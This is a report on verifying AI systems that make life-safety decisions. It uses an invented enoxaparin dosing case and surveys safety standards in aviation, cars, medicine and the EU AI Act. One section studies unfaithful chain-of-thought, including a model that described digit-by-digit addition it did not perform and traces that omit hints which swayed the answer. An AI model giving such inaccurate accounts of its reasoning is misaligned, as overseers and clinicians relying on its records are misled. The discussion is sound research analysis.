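# Verifying AI decisions on which lives depend: the standards, and what a traceable inference path must show

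## Life-safety decisions and inference paths

A life-safety decision is one in which an error can directly cause death or serious injury. Examples include setting the dose of a strong drug, commanding a car's brakes, and choosing an airport for a damaged aircraft to divert to. AI systems now make some of these decisions and shape others by recommending an action that a person then approves. Anyone who verifies such a system will want to trace its inference path, which is the sequence from the inputs through the intermediate steps to the output.

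The word "directly" excludes software that books hospital appointments, which may contribute to a death through a long chain of other people's choices. A system whose dosing advice a busy doctor approves in ten seconds is still included, because the doctor may not catch an error before it reaches the patient.

In this report, "life safety" covers any way of being killed or badly hurt, in any sector. The term has an older and narrower meaning in building regulation. The *Life Safety Code* (2024), from the US National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), covers the building features that reduce danger from fire and smoke, and sets minimum criteria for escape routes. The term is also familiar in American hospitals, which are inspected against that code. CMS's *Life Safety Code & Health Care Facilities Code Requirements* describes these inspections for facilities in the federal Medicare and Medicaid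 programmes.

### A dose of enoxaparin

Consider an AI system that recommends doses of enoxaparin, a blood thinner given by injection. The patient is invented: a woman of 82 who weighs 60 kg and has an acute deep vein thrombosis, a clot in one of the deep veins, usually in the leg. The dosing rules are real. On the US drug label from Sanofi-Aventis (2026), the treatment dose for her condition is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, which for her means 60 mg twice a day. If her creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 30 mL/min, the injection stays the same size and the frequency halves, to 60 mg once a day. (For hospital patients with normal kidneys the label also allows 1.5 mg/kg once a day. The case leaves that option aside.)

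Her age alone does not change the dose for a clot like hers, though it could be mistaken for a reason to lower it. The label does give a lower dose for people aged 75 and over, 0.75 mg/kg every 12 hours, but only for those with an ST-segment elevation heart attack.

The hazard is that the system recommends the twice-daily dose when her clearance is below 30. She would then receive 120 mg a day instead of the 60 mg on the label. Kidneys that weak remove the drug slowly, and Sanofi-Aventis puts exposure in such patients about 65% higher on average, based on 40 mg once a day, a smaller dose than hers. Too much enoxaparin can cause bleeding. Some patients on the drug have had major bleeds, some inside the skull and some fatal.

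### Hazards, safety functions and two kinds of checking

Safety engineers define a hazard as a potential source of harm. The definition comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, and the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2024) applies it to AI. Harm in the standard also includes damage to property and the environment, which life safety leaves out. For a system that decides or advises, it helps to state the hazard as a condition of the system, such as "the system is recommending an overdose". Engineers can then work backwards to its possible causes and forwards to whatever could stop the overdose from reaching the patient.

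A safety function brings a system into a safe state or keeps it there. The dose recommender is a potential source of harm, not a safety function. A check that blocks every twice-daily enoxaparin order when the recorded clearance is below 30 would be a safety function, and it need not contain any AI. In a car, by contrast, AI can be part of the safety function. If an emergency braking function relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, a failure of the network is a failure of the protection. ISO/IEC treat these two arrangements as separate uses of AI, and standards set the evidence required for a safety function according to its integrity level.

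Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are right for the real use. Suppose a hospital's specification for the recommender sets enoxaparin treatment at 1 mg/kg every 12 hours, or once a day if clearance is below 30. Engineers could verify the system on ten thousand simulated patients and find no deviation from that specification. The system would still overdose a man of 80 with the type of heart attack that calls for 0.75 mg/kg, because whoever wrote the specification forgot that the dose depends on the disease, a mistake only validation could have caught.

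Machine learning makes both kinds of checking harder. As ISO/IEC point out, data fills much of the role that a written specification has in ordinary software, so there may be no full statement of requirements to verify against. The deeper problem is that developers do not fully understand how a learned system works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how engineers justify trust in the most critical conventional systems, where the target is typically less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low failure rate, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works inside. Developers arrive at a learned system by experiment, and its workings are opaque, so they lack that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should place little trust in the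 AI and surround it with simpler guards.

A traceable inference path seems to restore some of the missing understanding, one decision at a time. How much it restores depends heavily on the kind of record available.

### Four records that share a name

A reasoning record is any stored account of an inference path. At least four quite different things go by that description, and for the woman of 82 they might look like this:

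| Record | What it might contain | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation of a rule engine | Condition: deep vein thrombosis. Clearance below 30: yes. Rule applied: once daily. Output: 60 mg once a day | Where the clearance figure came from, and whether the rule is right |
| Reasoning trace of a language model | A few paragraphs that discuss her weight, her kidneys and the label, and end in a dose | Whether those considerations determined the dose |
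| Account of the computation inside a neural network | A map of internal features, one of them perhaps active on signs of kidney disease, with their measured influence on the output | The parts of the computation nobody mapped, and any justification in clinical terms |
| Log | The chart data the model received, its query to the laboratory database, the reply, the recommendation, all with times | Everything that happened between input and output |

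A rule engine is a program that applies written if-then rules to facts. Its derivation lists the rules that fired and the values that triggered them. This list is the computation itself, so running it again gives the same answer. Language models can also produce such a record. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a framework called Faithful CoT, which translates a question into a program, for instance in Python, before solving it. The record is then faithful by construction, but only for problems that can be expressed in symbols, which excludes most open-ended reasoning. The translation can also introduce errors. If a language model misreads a doctor's note and writes "clearance 80" into the program, the dose will be wrong even though every step of the derivation is valid.

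A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes on the way to its answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought. Each piece of text the model generates becomes input for the next, so the trace can help produce the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes traces that form part of the computation from traces that rationalise an answer afterwards. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys evidence that a trace tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer right, while in other cases the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. A dosing decision that involves one threshold and one multiplication is easy for a current model, which probably does not need to write the steps down, so the trace may not show how the model reached the dose.

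A model's description of how it reached an answer can differ widely from its actual computation, even on trivial tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024, while it added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table ("a number near 36 plus a number near 60") with features that did addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and did not mention the lookup. This is one old model, and it gave the description after answering, so the experiment is weaker evidence about text written before an answer. But Barez and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which is that a network computes along many paths at once and a line of prose can follow only one of them. They concede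 that much of the evidence comes from smaller models.

Builders of life-critical systems still often rely on chain-of-thought traces. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used chain-of-thought, and found that 217 built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace reflects the model's computation. The assumption appeared in 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI and 14 of the 37 on autonomous robots. These subsamples are small, but the assumption was more common in them, where mistakes can injure people, than in the full sample.

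Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, instead of the written trace. They suppress or swap some activations and measure how the answer changes. This provides causal evidence that reading a trace cannot, and work of this kind revealed the lookup patterns in the addition example. But fine-grained techniques scale poorly to large models, less demanding ones give coarse or merely correlational results, and an intervention can change more than the researcher intended. Suppressing one route through the network may also change nothing because another takes over. A full account of how a large model got from a long hospital chart to one dose is therefore unlikely for now.

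A log is the most limited of the four. It holds the inputs, the outputs and the tool calls, which are requests the model sends to other software such as a laboratory database or a calculator. Its strength is that it involves no interpretation. If the log contains a kidney result from last March, then the model received that result, even if its trace refers to "current" kidney function. But a log can't show whether the model used the result.

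### Four questions about any record

The record of a decision is complete if it includes every factor that mattered to the decision, and faithful if it reports what actually determined the decision. Its steps are valid if each conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises, which are the facts and rules it takes as given, must also be true. People often confuse these four properties, and the presence of one is poor evidence for the next.

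The age trap shows the difference between the last two. Suppose the record for the woman of 82 contains the rule "patients of 75 and over receive 0.75 mg/kg". That premise is false, because the rule holds only for one type of heart attack. Now suppose the record correctly limits the rule to that type of heart attack but applies it to her clot anyway. The premises are then true, but the step is invalid. In both cases she gets 45 mg per injection instead of 60, but the first error requires correcting the rule and the second requires correcting the reasoning. A pharmacist with the label at hand could catch either mistake by reading the record.

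Reading a record is not enough to establish that it is faithful. A record might apply the right rule to the patient's weight and clearance and arrive at 60 mg once a day, when the model actually copied the dose from an order placed during her previous admission. The premises are true, the steps are valid and the dose is correct, but the record does not show how the model chose it. If the next patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the previous admission and the model copies the old dose again, that dose could be dangerous. A record can also accurately show bad reasoning, which is what an investigator hopes to find after an accident.

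A reasoning trace can contain a wrong step and still reach the right answer. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a trace that gives the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would have given the wrong result, so the trace leaves out part of the real computation.

Researchers disagree about whether a trace must be complete to be faithful. Barez and colleagues consider a trace unfaithful if it omits a critical cause of the answer, although it need not spell out every internal operation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any prose account of a network has to leave things out, and that omitting something differs from misreporting it. They planted hints in multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain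 answer. When a hint changed the model's choice, the trace failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. When they sampled 16 traces, however, one small model mentioned the professor in at least one of them about 90% of the time, so its omissions look more like brevity than concealment. Two other small models did so less than 50% of the time, and extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

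The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful traces seems right, but it is of limited use to a hospital, which stores one trace per decision, not sixteen. If that trace never mentions the patient's kidneys, the pharmacist has nothing to check in either case. The distinction does matter for the remedy. Requiring the system to report clearance every time may improve an incomplete record, but an unfaithful record can show the correct clearance even when the system based the dose on something else.

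## Which standard applies and how much evidence it asks for

The standard that applies to an AI system's life-safety decisions depends mostly on the sector, because regulators approve aircraft, cars and medical devices under separate laws, and each sector has its own technical standards. Within a sector, developers must supply more evidence when the hazard is more severe, and usually also when the AI has more authority, meaning it can do more before a person has a chance to stop it. For example, an AI that suggests a diversion airport and one that flies the aircraft there can both pick a runway that is too short, but the pilots have time to notice the mistake when the AI only suggests the airport.

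Where a sector has no standard of its own, engineers use the general one, IEC 61508. Several sector standards, including ISO 26262 for cars, are adapted from it, so its way of grading safety functions is worth knowing even when a sector standard applies.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each one corresponds to a band of tolerable failure rates, and the unit depends on how often the safety function has to act. These are the bands in the 2010 edition:

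| Level | Probability of failure when needed (function acts at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function acts more often, or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A continuously running SIL 4 function may fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years.

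To find the level, engineers compare the harm they expect without the safety function to the harm they will tolerate. The check that blocks twice-daily enoxaparin when creatinine clearance is below 30 can illustrate the arithmetic, although medical devices have their own standards and nobody would have to grade it this way. Suppose that at a small clinic the recommender suggests this overdose once every two years, one such overdose in ten causes a serious bleed, and the clinic will accept one such bleed in 10,000 years. Without the check, the clinic can expect 0.05 serious bleeds a year, but it will accept only 0.0001. The check must therefore cut the risk 500-fold, so it may fail at most 0.2% of the time when needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

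A manufacturer can estimate whether a hardware part meets such a figure, because relays and sensors wear out more or less at random and records of thousands of identical units give a failure rate. Software failures are systematic, which ISO/IEC define as having a deterministic link to a cause that only a change in the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove. If a programmer typed 20 instead of 30 into the enoxaparin check, the check would pass the overdose for every patient with a clearance of 25, and its "failure rate" would only measure how often such patients come in.

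IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how its developers built it. Its part on software lists techniques for each stage of development and how strongly it recommends each one at each level. For SIL 2 it highly recommends tests that execute every statement in the program, and for SIL 3 tests that take every branch. For SIL 4 it adds tests that show each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For SIL 3 and SIL 4 it also highly recommends tracing every safety requirement forward into the design and the tests. Software developed under the SIL 3 process may be used in a SIL 3 function. It is reasonable to expect more rigorous development to leave fewer dangerous mistakes, but there is no way to calculate the number in the table from the list of techniques.

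### Why learned models do not fit

A neural network has no written rules that an inspector can trace to requirements. In conventional software, an inspector can point at the line "if clearance is below 30, give once daily" and ask which requirement it implements. A language model instead has billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts together to reduce the error on examples, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The coverage tests also lose their meaning, because a network runs the same few multiplication routines whatever the input. One simulated patient may execute nearly every statement in the program but show almost nothing about how the program will handle the next patient.

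Mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, as ISO/IEC note, and some forbid its use. The difficulty is mostly in the trained model, because engineers can review the C++ libraries that execute a network like any other software. Werner (2025) takes a similar view of aviation in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, a work of German aerospace research, and calls a certification framework that relies on requirement-driven development unsuitable for AI-based systems.

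Some regulators and standards bodies restrict where a learned model may be used, others use evidence about data in place of the missing tracing, and most do some of both.

### The general standards: TR 5469 and TS 22440

The technical report from ISO/IEC, TR 5469, sorts each use of AI in two ways. One is the usage level, which describes the role of the AI relative to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
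|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | A network that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that diagnoses faults in a shutdown system |
| B1 | A development tool only, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of the enoxaparin check |
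| B2 | A development tool only, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model that writes the code of a fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A dose recommender whose errors determine how often the check must act |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it has no effect on it | A scheduling assistant on an isolated computer |

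The other is the technology class. AI is in Class I if developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards. It is in Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that close the gap, and in Class III if they cannot. ISO/IEC expect deep learning models to fall into Class II or III.

The class and usage level together determine what evidence is needed. Class I can follow the existing standards at every usage level. Class II needs additional requirements, which developers have to assemble for the application. When the report came out in January 2024, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate set of methods for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C. At level D the class makes no difference, because the AI cannot affect the safety function. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

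The large language model that recommends doses in the enoxaparin system is plausibly Class III, which leaves the developer without an accepted method at level C. The developer could instead design the check on the assumption that every recommendation might be wrong. The safety calculation would then not depend on the model's quality, and the developer could argue for level D. But the check would have to cover every dangerous dose of every drug the system handles, so the one rule about kidneys would not be enough.

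TR 5469 provides information but no requirements, so a developer cannot claim to conform to it. Its planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements but is still a draft. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed the committee-stage voting and comment period for the part with worked examples.

### Aviation

Aviation engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. They class failure conditions into four main categories, catastrophic, hazardous, major and minor, which correspond to development assurance levels A to D. A catastrophic failure, which typically destroys the aircraft, must be extremely improbable, by convention less than one in a billion flight hours. As in IEC 61508, developers show that software meets its level through the process they followed to develop it. Under DO-178C, the standard that certification authorities accept for conventional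 airborne software, level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adds a second scale, for authority, in a concept paper that has been its main guidance on machine learning since March 2024 (Issue 02). At Level 1, the AI assists, for example by suggesting a diversion airport, and a person decides and acts. At Level 2, the AI can select and carry out actions itself, but the crew oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the AI has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved. A later EASA overview for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) adds a Level 0 for AI that processes information with no direct user and no link to a decision.

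The two scales are separate. A system that only advises the crew is Level 1, but it could still need a high assurance level if a plausible wrong suggestion could bring down the aircraft before the crew noticed the error.

For now, EASA does not accept AI in the most critical functions. Under Issue 02, it will at first accept supervised learning (training on labelled examples) only where the AI component contains nothing at assurance level A or B. For unsupervised learning, it will accept only level D. Aircraft designers can sometimes lower a component's level by adding an independent backup, but EASA does not permit such reductions inside the AI component. EASA says it set these restrictions because experience with the guidance is limited and it does not yet have a way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives. It intends to revisit them as experience grows.

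Below that ceiling, developers must provide what EASA calls learning assurance. They must take planned, systematic steps to show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise to data it has not seen, and remain robust when conditions vary.

The work follows a W-shaped process. Conventional development follows a V, with requirements and design down one side and tests up the other, and machine learning adds a second V. Developers first set the requirements, collect and prepare the data, train the model and verify the result. They then convert the trained model into the version that will run on the aircraft, verify that version, check independently that they handled the data and the learning properly, and return to the original requirements. The second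 half is necessary because conversion can change the model's behaviour. For example, a network that recognises runways on a workstation may miss some after engineers round its weights to fit a small onboard processor.

The whole process depends on the operational design domain, the declared conditions under which the AI component is approved to work. For a runway detector, these could be daylight, visibility above five kilometres and a set range of approach angles. Developers use the domain to decide which data to collect, and in service a monitor uses it to detect when inputs have moved outside the tested conditions. EASA treats a correct and complete definition of the domain as a prerequisite for adequate data.

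A well-defined domain partly replaces the missing link between requirements and code. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an essay from June 2026, reports that EASA's newest draft describes the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The substitution is sensible but weaker, because tracing a line of code explains why the program gave an output, while the domain only establishes that the output occurred under conditions in which the model performed well on average. If a runway detector fails at one airport in clear daylight, the declared domain will not show why.

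Developers also lack instructions for producing much of this evidence. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, writes that EASA sets objectives without regulatory guidance on tools or methods, and that a key challenge is still keeping the system's operating conditions, the AI component's domain and the network itself traceable to one another. In 2025, the W-shaped process applied to supervised learning and included early ideas for unsupervised learning, but did not yet address reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (Christensen, 2025, *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*).

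EASA is slowly turning this guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven learning. EASA plans to address generative AI later, according to its announcement, reprinted in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, so the proposal does not cover a language model that advises pilots. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

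EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). It extends the guidance to Level 3 AI, to reinforcement learning, and to symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit rules and facts. The paper remains non-binding guidance.

Developers are building such systems in the meantime. Ryan describes one EASA competition finalist, FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the software is meant to let the crew trace its reasoning, and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. That would make it a Level 1 system. The maker's description is not enough to establish whether the displayed reasoning matches how the software reached its output.

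SAE, an American engineering society, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to do for learned models roughly what DO-178C does for conventional software. Like DO-178C, its practical effect depends on whether certification authorities recognise it. A common standard would help manufacturers who sell in both the US and Europe. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe the American and European approaches as complementary but currently different.

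### Road vehicles

In ISO 26262, authority is part of the grade. Engineers score each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for the driver or others to avoid the harm, up to 3). The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but when every score is at least 1, adding them gives the same result: a total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

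A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in a city street can cause a death, so severity is 3. Cars meet pedestrians constantly there, so exposure is 4. If an attentive driver would normally brake in time, controllability is 2, and the total of 9 gives ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability rises to 3, which gives ASIL D for the same network on the same street.

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can miss a person in a bulky costume even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It requires developers to look for conditions that expose the system's limits, reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. This search has no natural end, so developers need an argument for when to stop.

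ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects the two standards to machine learning. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data, and treat gaps in the data as a possible cause of dangerous errors. A training set with few pictures of people in wheelchairs has a safety defect, and the developers must show what they did about it. They then have to use the evidence to argue that the component is safe enough. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, focuses on that kind of argument for the whole vehicle.

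All of these standards are voluntary. Binding obligations come from vehicle approval and product liability law, and manufacturers use the ISO standards to show that they followed good practice. China launched its own automotive AI standard in September 2026, so manufacturers who sell there have another standard to consider.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on measured performance than the engineering standards do. It sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. For most devices in the highest class, the maker must supply scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective, often from clinical trials. Makers of most AI devices have so far used an easier route called 510(k), in which they show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

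The FDA's 2023 guidance on software in premarket submissions also grades documentation, and recommends the "enhanced" level if a software failure could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The developer has to judge that risk before counting any risk controls. If the enoxaparin recommender is a device, it therefore belongs in the enhanced category even if the separate check would catch all of its overdoses. The SIL calculation above instead used the recommender's errors to determine how much protection the check had to add.

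In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also says that makers of devices containing AI should describe how they collected their data and developed the model, test it on data independent of the training data, and report performance for relevant groups of patients as well as overall. Reporting by group matters a great deal for enoxaparin because, if 5% of patients have a clearance below 30, a system can get every one of them wrong and still be right for 95% of patients overall. Makers can also submit a plan for future changes to the model. If the FDA authorises it, they can make those changes without a new application each time.

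Even final FDA guidance does not bind companies, though the law behind it does. Software for doctors can fall outside the FDA's device rules if it meets certain conditions, including that the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies across sectors and sorts AI systems by risk. Its high-risk category includes many systems that make life-safety decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery and safety components in critical infrastructure as examples. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes critical infrastructure.

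Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, govern their data, write technical documentation, enable automatic logging, give users adequate information, and design for human oversight. They must also achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act does not define "appropriate" numerically and has no equivalent of the SIL bands, so technical standards have to supply most of the detail.

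One of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers. It deals with how a company organises its work, so conforming to it would be little evidence that a particular dose recommender is accurate. Using a European standard of this kind is voluntary, but once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

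The high-risk duties do not apply yet, partly because work on the standards has been slow. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a developer who classified a system under the original text should classify it again.

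In Europe the enoxaparin recommender would probably count as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, because a wrong dose can kill. It would then be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028, though medical device law already applies to it. The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but the EU has to take those duties into account when it writes the rules for each sector. NPA 2025-07 starts that work for aviation.

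### What is in force in December 2026

| Sector or scope | Document | What determines the level of evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | IEC 61508 | Risk reduction needed (SIL 1 to 4) | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| General | TR 5469 | Technology class and usage level | Published report, information only |
| General | TS 22440 | To follow from the final text | Draft |
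| Aviation, EU | EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Assurance level and AI level | Published guidance, not binding |
| Aviation, EU | NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | Assurance level and AI level | Drafts, consultations closed |
| Aviation, industry | ARP6983/ED-324 | Assurance level | Depends on recognition by authorities |
| Road | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | ASIL, and the remaining risk from performance limits | Published, voluntary |
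| Medicine, US | Device law | Device class | Binding |
| Medicine, US | FDA guidance on software and AI | Consequences of a failure | Not binding; the AI guidance appeared as a draft in 2025 |
| Cross-sector, EU | AI Act, high-risk duties | High-risk or not | Binding law; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Cross-sector, EU | EN 18286 | Same duties for all high-risk providers | Voluntary; presumption of conformity only after citation |

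A developer who needs approval before the drafts are final will have to agree on much of the evidence directly with the regulator. For this reason, EASA encourages aviation authorities to hold early, non-binding technical discussions with applicants. It suggests asking for the intended function, the operating limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring after deployment before discussing a detailed approval route. The applicant needs to state the operating limits before the two sides can discuss how many tests would be enough.

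## Deciding whether a reasoning record is needed and what it must show

Developers can justify trust in an AI system with outcome evidence, which measures how often the system is right or how people fare when it is in use. This evidence doesn't require knowing how the system reached a particular answer. A reasoning record takes extra work to produce and much more to verify, so it makes sense to ask first whether the decision's safety depends on one. Philosophers, computer scientists and pilots have given very different answers to that question.

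### The case for outcome evidence

Doctors often use treatments that nobody can fully explain. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades, although researchers are still unsure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used examples like this to argue that accuracy, established by careful testing, matters most in medical AI, and that demanding explanations in every case could harm patients. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that fairness does demand explanations when AI allocates scarce medical resources. But it accepts London's point that doctors cannot always explain why a treatment works, and that this often does their patients no harm.

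A convincing explanation can also be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. A record of a surgeon's reasoning would have looked sound at every step because the whole profession shared the mistaken premise.

A Swedish trial of breast screening shows how much outcome evidence can establish. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination. The AI decided which examinations needed two radiologists and which needed only one, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard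 method. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer.

The main question was whether AI would lead to more interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. The rate per 1,000 women was 1.55 with AI and 1.76 without. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could plausibly range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That is within the 20% increase the trial's protocol allowed, so AI passed, but the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

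A health service can use these figures to choose between the two methods without knowing why the AI found one image more suspicious than another. But the figures are averages for AI and radiologists together, because at least one radiologist read every examination. They do not support using AI to read mammograms alone, and they cannot explain why screening missed a particular woman's cancer.

### The case against opaque systems

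In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that designers should, from the start, build models people can follow. She objects to the common practice of fitting a second, simpler model to a black box and calling it an explanation. If the second model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong about the black box the other 10%, and the user does not know when. If it always agreed, it could replace the black box.

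Two models can agree on the answers without using the same factors. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the model's answers fairly well even though the model never uses race. A language model's reasoning trace can be unfaithful in the same way, even though it is not a second model.

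Rudin also disputes the belief that opaque models are more accurate. She finds that simple models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as weight and creatinine clearance. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, which helped it correct the data and discover false assumptions. She acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains for images, though she thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing them. Her argument is therefore much stronger for an enoxaparin dose, which depends on a diagnosis and two numbers, than for a mammogram.

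Researchers found one such false assumption in a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. A neural network was the most accurate model they tried, but it had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the mistake and correct it. A defender of outcome evidence can reply that the network correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the hospital's error would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that. Both points seem right, but someone has to notice that the purpose has changed, which is easier with a model that people can read.

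*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and suggests that even one false positive or false negative could be too many in a high-stakes decision. No system could meet this as a standard for approval. Radiologists would also fail it, since two of them missed about a quarter of the cancers in the Swedish trial.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 position paper by the European Cockpit Association and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations, calls "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in air traffic control and in maintenance. By this the two groups mean systems whose inputs, processing and decisions nobody can understand or trace. They want AI to offer the pilot options instead of one fixed answer, and to show how it selected the options and how confident it is in them. Both groups represent people whose jobs are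 at stake, and they offer no measurements. Their best argument is that a pilot who remains accountable for the flight needs enough information to disagree with the AI.

Hospitals have a similar practical problem, because an accurate system helps nobody if the staff ignore it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability partly because clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. A hospital could test this by measuring patient outcomes with each system in use, so the argument is more compatible with outcome evidence than it first appears.

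### When outcome evidence is enough

Outcome evidence works best when the harm is common enough to count. The Swedish trial included more than 100,000 women but had only about 80 interval cancers in the AI group and 90 in the other, so its estimate is wide. Serious bleeds from the enoxaparin recommender would be much rarer. Without the safety check, the small clinic in the earlier calculation would have one about every 20 years, so observing ten in a year would take 200 clinics.

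Developers can partly avoid this problem if they know the right answer in advance. They can tell that a twice-daily dose was wrong before a patient bleeds, because the drug's label gives the correct dose. They can also run the recommender on thousands of stored charts and count the errors, but they will still miss rare combinations that the charts do not contain. A reasoning record can help with those if it exposes a bad method, such as copying the previous dose, before the method produces a bad result.

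A trial also needs a comparison that people can make safely. Breast screening suits a trial because it involves many similar decisions, has a standard alternative and produces results within a few years. No airline could randomly assign damaged aircraft to different diversion systems. A trial's result also applies only to the system tested. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, warns against assuming that evidence from one configuration remains valid after a material change. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022 and reported on interval cancers in 2026. A developer who updates a model every few months cannot repeat a trial like that for each version.

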